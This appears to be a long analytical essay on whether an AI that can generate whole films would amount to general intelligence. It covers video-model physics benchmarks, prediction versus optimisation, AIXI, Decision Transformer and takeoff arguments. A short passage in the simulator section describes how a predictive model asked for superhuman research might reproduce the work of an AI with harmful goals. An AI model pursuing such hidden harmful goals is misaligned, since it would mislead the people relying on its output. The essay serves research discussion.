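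A deeper problem is that a generated video can differ from the real recording it is compared with and still be physically valid. A generated ball might bounce left where the real one bounced right, for example. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that the test can penalise such outcomes. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) avoids this by checking whether the generated motion obeys conservation laws, as any valid motion must. It used 130 real videos as starting points and found that the models of the time still struggled, even when their output looked good.

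Low scores today are weak evidence about what a far better model could do. The top score on the original test rose from 29.5 to 62.6 by mid-2026. Some of the gain probably came from developers tuning their systems to the test, which had become a competition target, and the record-holding method used a separate model to help steer and select the videos. But scores show no sign of levelling off yet. A score of 100 would show that a model can predict five seconds of tabletop physics. That would be strong evidence that it has a world model of tabletops, but it wouldn't test whether the model understands chemistry, economics or computer science.

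### Plausible is easier than correct

Four models have scores both on Physics-IQ Verified and on WorldModelBench, which rates how well a video respects physics without requiring it to match a recorded outcome. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports both, for models starting from a single image:

| Model | Respects physics (WorldModelBench, out of 5) | Matches the real outcome (Physics-IQ Verified, out of 100) |
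|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 4.50 | 30.2 |
| Cosmos v2.5 2B | 4.43 | 30.7 |
| WAN 2.2 I2V-A14B | 4.45 | 32.2 |
| WAN 2.2 TI2V-5B | 4.35 | 27.7 |

All four score close to 90% for respecting physics and about 30% for getting the outcome right. The tests use different scenes and scales, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction is what we would expect if the answer is no. A convincing film has to pass something like the physics test in the middle column, while an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will stand needs the correct outcome, which the right column measures.

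Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 are more reliable at putting the right objects in a video than at making those objects behave plausibly. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) breaks each prompt into questions about objects, actions and physics, and has an AI system answer them from the video. Sora 2 scored 0.95 out of 1 on objects, 0.75 on actions and 0.69 on physics, while Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68.

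Some of the errors seem to come from associations in the training data. In the tests by Motamed and colleagues, the model Lumiere turned a red pool table green, presumably because most pool tables are green. When a burning match was lowered into water, Runway's Gen 3 made a candle appear and light up. It may have done so because candles are often near burning matches, but the water should have put the match out.

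### Is predicting pixels the wrong method?

LeCun's objection that continuous sensory data leave too much uncertainty to predict pixel by pixel may explain these errors. Suppose a camera is about to pan into the next room. Nobody can predict the pattern on the carpet, but a model scored on every pixel during training still has to use capacity on it. That leaves less capacity for things that can be predicted, such as where a falling cup will land.

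LeCun and his colleagues have developed an alternative called a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns video into a compact description. Another, the predictor, forecasts the description of what comes next. Since the forecast never has to become a picture, it can leave out visual details such as the carpet.

Current video generators already avoid part of the problem. They work on compressed video and generate one possible future instead of averaging over all of them, so they can invent a carpet without having to predict the exact one. Their training may still neglect how things move.

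*World Models Need a Physical Registry* comes close to a direct test. The researchers took existing video generators and added a forecast from a JEPA:

1. The JEPA looks at the starting image and forecasts a compact description of seven later moments.
2. The generator receives this forecast in a set of extra slots, next to the noisy video that it is cleaning up.
3. During training, the slots are scored on how well they match the JEPA's description of what really happened.

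This raised Cosmos 3 Nano's score on Physics-IQ Verified from 37.3 to 43.6 while adding only 0.45% to its parameters. That is about the same score as Cosmos 3 Super, which is four times as large. In a test on one of the smaller models, ordinary training on the same data barely helped. Extra slots without a forecast in them didn't help either.

LeCun seems to be half right. Ordinary training had left the generators with a weakness in modeling motion, and a system that doesn't predict pixels could partly correct it with few resources. But the improved system still generates video, so the result doesn't support his view that the approach will fail. It also suggests that developers can fix some weaknesses of video models without waiting for larger ones, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts based on today's errors.

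### Right answers without the right law

A model can also predict well for the wrong reasons. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with circles moving on circles around the Earth. Their tables were useful for over a thousand years, but nobody could have used them to work out the path of a rocket to Mars.

Bingyi Kang and colleagues looked for this problem in video models in 2024. They trained models on simulated collisions and other simple motions, then tested them inside and outside the range of speeds and sizes used in training. The models did well inside the range and poorly outside it, as if they were copying the nearest training example. More training data and larger models helped with new combinations of familiar elements, but did not fix the failures outside the range. Motamed and colleagues interpret this work more hopefully, as a sign that video models can learn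 physical laws given enough data.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found something similar in 2025 with a model trained on orbits. The model predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict the force on each planet, the forces did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

Both experiments used small models and narrow data, so their results may not apply to a much better system. A model trained only on orbits can predict them using shortcuts that work for orbits. If it also had to predict tides, thrown balls and falling apples, a single law of gravity might be the simplest way to handle all of them. Broad training data could therefore lead a model to learn real laws, an effect these experiments couldn't detect.

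Accurate predictions of familiar cases are weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying law. Films consist largely of familiar cases, such as people walking, pouring drinks and driving cars. A model trained on millions of hours of such footage would seldom have to go beyond its training data. A convincing film would therefore leave open whether the model had learned physics or a very large collection of examples.

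### Mazes and puzzles

Some of the most surprising evidence that video models understand the world comes from puzzles. A user gives the model a picture of a maze and asks for a video of a red square moving to the exit. If the square reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the model has solved the maze by drawing the solution. Researchers call this *chain-of-frames* reasoning, by analogy with the chain-of-thought reasoning that language models write out in words.

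Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025 with Google's Veo 3, which solved mazes and did other visual tasks that nobody had trained it to do. According to *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025), researchers have since mostly tried to measure this ability with benchmarks and to improve it, for instance by training models on videos of correct solutions.

The results from 2026 are mixed. *Thinking in Frames* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a video model on mazes and on tangrams, puzzles in which flat pieces fit together into a shape. The model did well on kinds of puzzle it had not seen before. In the mazes, it also handled longer and more complex paths better when it could generate a longer video. This resembles how language models improve when they can generate more text before answering, and it is hard to explain if the video model is only copying familiar clips.

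Video models do much worse on harder tests. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), which includes Sudoku, jigsaws and mazes, scored the video model Kling 1.6 at 77.0% for visual quality but 1.6% for reaching the right result. Kling 1.6 is now an old model, but *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) tested newer ones, including Seedance 2.0, and found success rates below 25% on tasks that required logically grounded video and close to zero on interactive tasks.

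*Can World Simulators Reason?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier test that covered a wider range of skills. Its 72 prompts included visual Sudoku, changing a lightbulb and choosing the right tool for a job. Seven models made five videos for each prompt, and AI judges marked them against detailed criteria. Liu and colleagues also found a large gap between how good the videos looked and how well the models reasoned.

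Successes are stronger evidence than failures here. If Veo 3 can solve a maze without being trained to, then learning to predict video can produce some problem-solving ability, and a better model will presumably have more of it. A failure only shows that one model couldn't do one task in the attempts made. The maze results are therefore the best evidence that a much stronger video model might understand more than how things look. They are also relevant to whether a world model could be used for planning, which a later section covers.

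Still, a model could fail every test in *ViGoR-Bench* and make a good film, even one about a Sudoku champion. When a character fills in a Sudoku, the camera might show the grid for two seconds, and almost nobody will check the digits.

### When a language model writes the story

The argument so far depends on the assumption that one model does everything. In a prompt-to-film pipeline, a language model writes the script, which can specify that the man has a knife in his sleeve and whom he means to kill. The video model gets only an instruction to show a man at dinner reaching into his sleeve, and it can generate the shot without being given the reason.

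Using a pipeline removes most of the support that Yudkowsky's argument gives to premise 1. The interesting part of his argument concerns hidden causes such as plans and beliefs, which the video model in a pipeline no longer has to infer. The model mostly has to handle a few seconds of visible physics at a time.

A language model can also handle some of the physics. If it predicts that the duck will stop the dominoes and puts this in the prompt, the video model only has to draw the result. There are hints of this in test scores, but they are hard to interpret. Cosmos 3 Nano scored 30.2 on Physics-IQ Verified with ordinary prompts, and 37.3 in a published result that used prompts expanded by a language model. The two runs may have differed in other ways, and the expanded prompts also followed a format NVIDIA recommends. In a separate comparison, Rädsch and colleagues found that expanding the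 prompts added only about one point.

A script in which six characters deceive each other for two hours without contradictions would be evidence that the language model that wrote it can keep track of beliefs and plans. The script would be equally good evidence if it were never filmed, so anyone who wants to know how well AI understands people can test the language model without waiting for a film.

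## How does predicting the world differ from optimising within it?

Premise 2 of the film argument is that an accurate world model amounts to general intelligence. If premise 1 is true and a film model contains an accurate simulation of the world, its owner could describe any situation and watch what happens next. But an inventor starts with the outcome she wants and needs a way to bring it about.

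Depending on the problem, getting from the simulation to the invention can take almost no extra work or more computing power than anyone will ever have. Both the film argument and the usual objection to it tend to leave this out.

### The two tasks

A generative model draws a sample *x* from a distribution it has learned:

x ~ P(x | prompt)

Here ~ means "drawn at random from", and P(x | prompt) is the probability of each possible video given the prompt. An optimiser computes something else:

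best action = arg max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x | a) U(x)

P(x | a) is the probability of outcome *x* if the agent takes action *a*, and the *utility* U(x) is a number for how good that outcome is. The sum is the average utility expected from an action, and "arg max" means the action with the highest sum.

Suppose most commuters in a city leave home at 8:00 and a third of them arrive late, while the few who leave at 7:40 are nearly always on time. A good generative model asked for a film of a morning commute will usually show someone leaving at 8:00, because most people do. An optimiser that gives high weight to punctuality will select 7:40, even though few people leave then.

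The optimiser also needs P(x | a) to describe what an action causes. Footage mixes this up with whatever made people act in the first place. Open umbrellas and rain go together in footage, so a model that is shown an umbrella should expect rain, even though opening an umbrella doesn't cause rain. People in films nearly always act for a reason, but Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing model avoided the problem because it learned from random driving, where the steering isn't a response to anything on the track.

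Engineers increasingly build single networks that do some predicting and some optimising. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes how video generators and models that predict actions have blurred the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating interactions and generating actions. The two formulas still differ when one network handles both, and the formula for optimising still needs a utility function, which ordinary training on video doesn't supply.

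### A lock with a million codes

A safe with a six-digit code has a million possible codes, and only one opens it. A perfect simulator of the safe can show what happens when any given code is entered. Finding the right code by testing them one by one in the simulator takes about 500,000 tries on average and a million at worst. If each try were a 15-second clip at Google's price for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, the average search would cost about $525,000. Adding two digits to the code would multiply that cost by a hundred.

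Generating a film of someone opening a safe takes much less computation than finding the safe's six-digit code, but it doesn't help find the code, since any six digits will do in a film. The model will show a plausible code, perhaps the birthday of the hero's daughter, rather than the true one.

It is different if the simulator contains the mechanism of one particular safe. By Bayes' rule,

P(code | opens) = P(opens | code) × P(code) / P(opens)

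P(opens | code) is 1 for the true code and 0 for all the others, so P(code | opens) is 1 for the true code. A model that could condition perfectly on "this safe opens" would therefore produce the solution, and prediction and optimisation would be equivalent. But the simulator only provides P(opens | code), for one code at a time, so someone still has to compute P(code | opens). The obvious method is *rejection sampling*, which means generating videos with random codes and discarding those in which the door stays shut. On average, it takes a million videos to get one in which the door opens.

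So a film model can fail to open the safe because it lacks information about this safe, or because using the information it has would take too much computation. More footage could help with the first problem but not the second.

If the lock clicked whenever a digit was right, a burglar could find the digits one at a time, in at most 60 tries. There would still be a million codes and the simulator would be no better, but the burglar could tell when a code was partly right. Similar feedback is probably why such a small controller was enough in Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment. A controller that stays on the track slightly longer scores slightly more, so the search can improve it in small steps.

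Engineers can measure whether a change makes a model slightly better, so AI research seems closer to a search with feedback on partial progress than to one without it. This favours the argument that an AI able to generate a whole film would imply rapid takeoff, though each measurement may require an expensive training run.

### Easy to run forwards, hard to run backwards

Computer scientists have a general version of the silent lock called a *one-way function*, a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to undo. Multiplying two primes, as in Yudkowsky's example, is probably one. No known method would let an ordinary computer recover two 300-digit primes from their product in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of cryptography depends on them.

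If one-way functions (functions that are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse) do exist, a generative model can be excellent at producing samples but very bad at producing ones that meet a particular need. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proved this for diffusion models, which generate by removing noise, as Sora did. The proof uses data made of pairs (*s*, *f(s)*), where *s* is a random string of bits and *f* is a one-way function. Generating a pair is easy, because a computer can pick any *s* and calculate *f(s)*. But generating a pair with a given second half requires reversing *f*.

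A diffusion model has to learn to remove noise from its data at every noise level, and for simple pairs this might itself be too hard. Gupta and colleagues therefore encoded *f(s)* in the exact position of a very fine grid of values. Heavy noise blurs the grid away and light noise leaves it readable, so a network of moderate size can represent what it needs at every level. A poor model therefore can't explain why conditioning is hard.

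They also found that, under a somewhat stronger assumption about one-way functions, no general method does much better than rejection sampling, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of measurements a sample must match. Each shot in "Hell Grind" was selected from about 64 clips, which is six bits of selection. Sixty bits would require about a billion billion clips.

This result is about the worst case. Diffusion models do well at many everyday kinds of conditioning, such as filling in the missing part of a photograph. Agents can't undo one-way functions either, however intelligent they are, and human engineers design aeroplanes without undoing any. So one-way functions show that there is no shortcut that turns every simulator into the matching optimiser, but they don't show that useful problems lack shortcuts.

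### What remains once prediction is solved

Supporters of the film argument can fairly reply that prediction is the difficult part of intelligence, and that once it is solved, choosing actions adds only a few symbols to the mathematics. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote out this mathematics, combining a general theory of prediction with a general rule for decisions to define an ideal agent he called AIXI.

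AIXI lives through numbered cycles. In each cycle it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. It chooses its action in cycle *k* as follows:

a<sub>k</sub> = arg max<sub>a<sub>k</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub></sub> [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

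- *Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>* is the predictor. Each *q* is a computer program that might be running the agent's world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The sum covers every program that, given the agent's actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question, including all those the agent has already received. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple explanations count for more.
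- *[r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>]* is the total reward from now until the last cycle, *m*. It plays the part of utility.
- Each *Σ* over *o* and *r* averages over what might happen in one cycle.
- Each *max* picks the best action in a later cycle, given what has happened by then. Computer scientists call this alternation of averages and maxima *expectimax* search.
- *arg max* returns the best action for the present cycle. AIXI takes it, sees what happens and does the calculation again.

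The predictor on its own is *Solomonoff induction*, a theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s, extended to take actions as input. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests that ideal intelligence may be just ideal inference combined with ideal decision-making, which is the conclusion that supporters of the film argument need.

But a short formula can be hard to compute. AIXI's predictor is a single sum, yet no computer can calculate it exactly, which Hutter names as AIXI's main drawback. Even if prediction took no computation, the search would still take a great deal. With ten possible actions and ten possible results in each cycle, looking ten cycles ahead means comparing 10<sup>20</sup> possible futures.

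The theory is also stronger for prediction than for action. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes prediction as essentially closed for *non-reactive* environments, which the predictor doesn't affect. For AIXI, *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) says the optimality results are not yet strong enough to remove all doubt. One reason is that a weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever she predicted, while someone who takes one path never finds out where the other led. A model trained on recorded footage is like the forecaster, because it can check each prediction against what the footage shows next.

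AIXI partly supports the film argument, because it shows that an agent with a goal needs no understanding beyond what a good enough predictor provides. But the predictor has to predict the consequences of the agent's own actions, which is more than generating a film requires.

### Agents need world models, but do world models make agents?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved something close to the reverse of the film argument. They showed that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to.

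Their proof works by giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose the environment contains an unreliable vending machine, and the agent has to press its button 100 times. The agent can press a red switch first and then succeed if the machine works at most *r* times, or press a blue switch first and succeed if the machine works more than *r* times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely to succeed. If it changes from blue to red when *r* reaches about 70, the machine works about 70% of the time. By repeating this for every action in every situation, an experimenter can reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's choices.

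The theorem also puts a limit on the error in each reconstructed probability:

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

*P* is the true probability, *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and *δ* is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with a *δ* of 10%, the probability can be estimated to within about 0.11 using goals with 51 steps, and to within about 0.011 using goals with 5,001 steps.

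The result assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues also assumed that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the last two assumptions, provided that *δ* is below one half. The agent must still have multi-step goals, because Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that only cares about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model.

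The method was also tested on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the reconstruction still had a low average error.

The theorem makes world models more relevant to takeoff than sceptics sometimes allow. AI systems that model the world badly can't become general agents, so progress on world models removes one possible obstacle. But the film argument depends on the converse, that a system with an accurate world model is a general agent or nearly one, and this doesn't follow from the theorem. Richens and colleagues mention agents that learn a world model but still act badly because they plan badly.

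The rules of chess are a perfect world model of chess, since they determine which position follows from any move. A child can learn them in an afternoon, but nobody knows whether White can force a win.

The converse is nearly true in very small worlds. Given an accurate model and a clear goal, a planning algorithm can work out what to do without any more experience, and in a world with 20 states it can do so almost instantly. But a world of 300 on-off switches has about 10<sup>90</sup> states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A model can describe such a world compactly, one switch at a time, but a planner can't check every state, so it has to find some structure to exploit, like the clicks of the lock.

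### Asking the model for success

There is a way to get useful actions out of a predictor without any explicit search, which is to ask it what happens in cases that turn out well. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, made this into a method for playing games and controlling simulated robots. It works in three steps:

1. The developers collect recordings of play and label each moment with the *return*, the total reward that the player went on to get.
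2. A network learns to predict the next action from the return, the situation and what came before.
3. To play, the user enters a high return, and the system takes whatever action the network predicts. After each reward, it subtracts the points from the return still to come.

Chen and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer, which predicts the actions that would lead to a requested reward, matched or beat the best comparable methods of the time on Atari games and other tests. If this approach always worked, the gap between prediction and optimisation would nearly disappear. Someone could get a working plan by asking a good enough film model for a film in which the plan succeeds.

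Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what the method really computes. With unlimited data, the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, given return *g*, is

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

P(a | s) is how often the recorded players took the action, and the fraction is how much more common the return *g* was among those who did. So the method starts from the players' habits and shifts towards the actions that went along with success.

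Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that this is enough to find the best actions under some strict conditions. The same action in the same situation must nearly always have the same result, the recordings must include runs that achieved the target, and the user must know the right target to ask for. If so, the average return falls short of the target by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H<sup>2</sup>

where *ε* is the chance of an unexpected result at each step, *α* is the share of recorded runs that reached the target, and *H* is the number of steps, each worth up to one point. In a ten-step game where 1% of runs reached the target, an *ε* of one in 100,000 guarantees a return within about 0.1 points of it. With an *ε* of one in a thousand, the limit is about 10 points, the most anyone can score, so the guarantee is worthless.

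### Lucky winners and missing examples

If *ε* is larger, the method can fail to distinguish luck from skill. A request for a film about someone making a hundred million dollars in a day may well produce one about a lottery winner. That film is accurate, because most people who make that much in a day do it by winning a lottery, but buying lottery tickets is a bad plan.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a small gambling game. One option always pays 1 point. Another pays 1 point half the time but loses so much otherwise that it costs 2.5 points on average. A third is also a gamble and never pays exactly 1. In the recordings, players choose each option equally often. A model conditioned on winning 1 point therefore sees two safe choices for every lucky gamble, and it gambles a third of the time. Its average result is

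⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 ≈ −0.17

even though it could have had 1 point for certain. More data wouldn't help, because the model has learned the true proportions.

To fix this, Paster and colleagues propose sorting the recorded runs into groups that differ in how the player acted but not in how lucky the player was, then conditioning the predictor on a group's average return. On their version of the gambling game, this raised the score from about zero to the full 1 point. It also won more games of Connect Four against a random opponent, scoring 0.99 out of 1 instead of 0.8. The optimiser's formula does the same averaging over luck, so the fix adds part of the optimiser to the predictor.

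Missing examples cause problems even when outcomes don't depend on luck. Suppose some recorded drivers went from Lyon to Geneva and turned back, while others went from Geneva to Milan. A planner can join the two routes, but a model that conditions on reaching Milan from Lyon has no such trip in its records. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that this method can't in general join runs in this way, even with unlimited data. They also constructed a game without any luck in which the number of recordings the method needs grows as 10<sup>H/2</sup>, where H is the number of steps, so 20 steps would require about ten billion recordings.

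In their experiments, the method failed when a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, because almost no recorded run ended with a net gain. It worked well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, as with the lock that clicks. Decision Transformer did best on a small set of demonstrations by human players who were good but not perfect.

### A padlock and three cards

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested a predictor on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten switches were the same in every game, while those of the other five changed. The predictor learned from recordings of experts who knew the whole code and opened the lock without a mistake.

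The model learned the first ten switch settings and had to guess the rest. In the recordings, experts always opened the lock after setting the switches, so the model treated its own guesses as an expert's and predicted that the lock would open. The researchers then trained it further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled. Its false confidence fell by about seven-eighths on their measure, but the share of locks it opened barely rose, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training corrected how the model treated its guesses without giving it the code.

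They use a card game to describe another failure. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever comes later, and anything else loses. Suppose a predictor learns from players who choose at random. Most players who start with a diamond choose a heart later and lose, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond. When asked to win, the predictor therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. These odds fit the recorded players but not the predictor itself, which would always follow a first diamond with two more and win.

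In this case, further training does help. If the predictor learns from its own games and someone asks it to win again, the odds of starting with a diamond double each time:

| Play | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on winning once | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Twice | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Three times | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Four times | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| Five times | 8/9 | 17/18 |

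Douglas and colleagues proved that this process approaches the best possible play in any finite game that ends in success or failure, as long as every action starts with some chance of being chosen. When a small model played first at noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of the process raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, with a draw counting as half a win.

A formula shows why it works. For a single choice, conditioning on success *k* times gives each action a probability proportional to

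P(a) × P(success | a)<sup>k</sup>

With *k* = 0 this is imitation, and with *k* = 1 it is Decision Transformer's method. As *k* grows, the most reliable action is chosen more often, and in the limit it is always chosen, which is the optimiser's arg max. Prediction and optimisation are then two ends of a scale, and a predictor can move towards optimisation by learning from its own successes.

That is probably the best argument for premise 2, but it requires the predictor to have some successes to learn from. If a predictor knows nothing about a six-digit lock and gets no clues from wrong guesses, it still needs about a million tries to open the lock for the first time.

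### What newer systems add

Image and video generators already have a setting that works roughly this way, called *guidance*, which pushes each step of the noise removal further towards the prompt. Stronger guidance has an effect similar to a larger *k*. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) derived a direct relation between guidance and better choices of action, and found that performance rose reliably as they increased the guidance. So developers could get some optimisation from the same kind of generator that makes films by slightly changing how they use it. But *π∗0.6* (2025), which describes a robot-control model, warns that very strong guidance can lead to extreme and aggressive actions.

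That model also replaces the raw return with a more informative measure, using a method called RECAP, which *ExToken* (2026) explains. A separate network learns to estimate how well things will go from each situation. The system uses these estimates to judge whether an action did better than expected, which researchers call the action's *advantage*, and then learns to predict actions given a good advantage. It can repeat the process as new experience comes in. This reduces the effect of luck somewhat, because a reckless action that happened to succeed no longer has to count as a good example.

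Other successors have made similar changes. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes versions of Decision Transformer that get their targets from *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the goal and could value Geneva because it leads to Milan. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists several more attempts to join partial successes, for instance by generating waypoints. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls the difficulty of joining partial successes the central limitation of the approach. In *ReGuide* (2026), the guidance comes from a model that predicts the effects of actions, trained on both successful and failed attempts.

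Most of these systems improved because they were given a way to judge actions, fresh experience, or both. These additions can be small compared with the predictor, which counts in favour of the film argument. But the systems all start from recordings that include the actions taken, and usually some measure of how well things went. Ordinary footage includes neither. A film of a chemist at work shows her pouring a clear liquid into a flask, but not what the liquid is or whether the experiment could be repeated. The only score that usually comes with a film is how many people liked it.

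## Could a film model do research by simulating researchers?

A supporter of the film argument can try to avoid the search problem by having a character do the searching. The user would ask for a film in which an AI researcher discovers a better way to train AI systems, writes it legibly on a whiteboard and explains it to a colleague. The user would then copy down the method and use it to train a better film model, which would generate a film showing an even better method.

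If this worked, it would be the most direct route from film generation to recursive self-improvement. The film model wouldn't need goals of its own or access to a computer, because the user would do everything except the thinking. But it would only work if what the simulated researchers write on the whiteboard is correct.

### Simulators and the characters inside them

In 2022, a pseudonymous writer called Janus argued that models like GPT-3 are best understood as simulators. On this view, the model is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like things that exist under those laws. The laws of physics have no goals, but they allow for chess players who want to win. Similarly, a model that only predicts can produce characters with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of what the model can compute. So the whiteboard film doesn't require a video model with goals,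 because the researcher in the film can have them.

In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined how people might use such a model, an approach they called conditioning predictive models. They compared the training data to recordings from cameras pointed at the world, and the model to a forecast of what those cameras would record in a given situation. For a video model, this comparison is almost literally true. One use they considered was asking the model for the research that skilled people would produce, especially on AI safety. This is appealing partly because a good prediction of a careful human researcher should be about as trustworthy as the researcher.

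They also saw a danger in asking for too much. If the user describes work too good for any person to have done, the most likely explanation is that an AI did it. The model would then predict what that AI would write, and the AI might have harmful goals. The researcher in the whiteboard film would in effect be copying out an AI's answer. A user can avoid this problem by asking only for discoveries that people could make, but those would be less impressive.

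### Most discoveries on film are fake

Footage contains many more people who seem to discover something than people who really do. Suppose the training data has one genuine recording of a researcher explaining a big advance for every thousand scenes from dramas, adverts and over-optimistic presentations. A model that has learned these proportions will imitate the genuine kind about once in a thousand videos. If the user adds bad lighting, a bored audience and an argument about the third decimal place to the prompt, and these details together are 50 times as common in genuine recordings as in the other scenes, the share rises to about 5%.

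But the genuine recordings show discoveries that people have already made, and the user wants a new one. Asking for a lecture from 2035 doesn't solve this, because any lecture from 2035 in the training data is fiction. Even a perfect simulation of a real researcher's afternoon would usually show an idea that doesn't work, since most research ideas don't.

The best reply is that one could generate many films and test what is on each whiteboard. If one film in ten thousand contains a method that works, a hundred thousand films should contain about ten. At Google's price for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, a hundred thousand 15-second clips would cost about $105,000. Testing a hundred thousand training methods would cost far more. At $1,000 each, which doesn't buy a very informative experiment, the total would be $100 million. The one-in-ten-thousand rate is also invented, and if the model generates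 formulas only to look right on screen, the real rate could be very close to zero.

### How much can a character think?

A character can't do more thinking than the model computes. In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for a very fast takeoff), Dearnaley (2023) says the abilities of a person simulated by a language model can't exceed what the model can compute in one pass through its network, though they can be far lower. A huge model might therefore flawlessly portray someone of ordinary ability.

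The limit on reasoning is tighter for a video model, because it spends most of its computation for each frame on visual details such as hair, shadows and reflections. A real researcher might think for three weeks before writing down a formula, but the model can cut past those weeks and show a formula that is only a guess.

One reply is that the character can work through problems on the whiteboard, as language models do when they write out intermediate steps. The maze experiments suggest that video models can do something similar. To multiply two 20-digit numbers by hand, a person multiplies 400 pairs of digits, and each pair is easy. A character could do the same, as long as the digits don't change when she walks in front of them. But if each step has a 99% chance of being correct and legible, there is only about a 2% chance that all 400 will be.

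Another reply is that a language model could reason for as long as it needs before rendering starts, then pass the finished method to the video model. This would remove the limit, but then the language model would do the research, and the film would only show an actor copying out the answer.

### The price of rendering a researcher

Suppose the character writes 20 words a minute and the method takes 5,000 words to describe. Writing it on screen would take more than four hours of film, which would cost about $1,050 at $0.07 a second. Language model providers charge by the *token*, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, a language model could write the same description for about 7 cents, roughly a fifteen-thousandth of the film's cost.

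The comparison gets worse when a problem needs a lot of reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI set AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. More than 10,000 agents produced about 130 billion tokens, according to Moneycontrol figures repeated in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026). If film characters spoke all of that at 150 words a minute, the film would last about 1,200 years and cost about $2.7 billion to generate.

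Video carries some information that is hard to put into words, such as how a cup slips out of a robot's hand. That could make films useful for some kinds of engineering, but a training method is written in mathematics and code, which are already text. A developer who could get a video model to put a working method on a whiteboard could presumably get a language model to write one for much less money. So we should expect AI systems to make discoveries in text well before they make any in films.

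### Nobody has filmed a superhuman researcher

Dearnaley's main argument is that a model trained on human output has no examples of anyone far cleverer than people. He points out that screenwriters are bad at portraying geniuses, who make mistakes on screen that viewers can see coming. Some effects of greater intelligence are easy to extrapolate, such as working faster and making fewer errors. It is much harder to predict how a far cleverer person would solve a problem that nobody has solved, or what she could do if she had grown up among equals and learned from generations of them.

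He guesses, generously in his view, that a model trained on human text could extrapolate to people with an IQ of about 240, although he accepts that IQ may not mean much at that level. To go further, these simulated people would have to write at least another internet's worth of text, on which developers would train the next model. He relies on a rule called the Chinchilla scaling laws, which says that larger models need proportionally more training data. If each generation is *k* times as intelligent as the last, and needs a network at least *k* times as large, then

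cost of the new text = *k* times as much text × *k* times the computation per word = *k*<sup>2</sup>

Going from an IQ of 100 to 240 makes *k* equal to 2.4, so producing the new text would take about 5.8 times as much computation as simulating people of average intelligence writing the original internet. (AI developers needed almost no computation to get the original, because people had already written it.) If the available computing power also grows by a factor of *k*, each generation takes *k* times as long as the one before. With *k* = 2, if the first generation took one year, the next three would take two, four and eight years, so the process would slow down instead of taking off rapidly.

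The last part of this argument is shaky. Dearnaley says he cherry-picked the growth rate of computing power to get an interesting result, and he expects much faster growth until hardware approaches physical limits. He also notes that the cost of experiments would slow progress. A simulated scientist's paper is of little use as training data unless someone has actually done the experiment.

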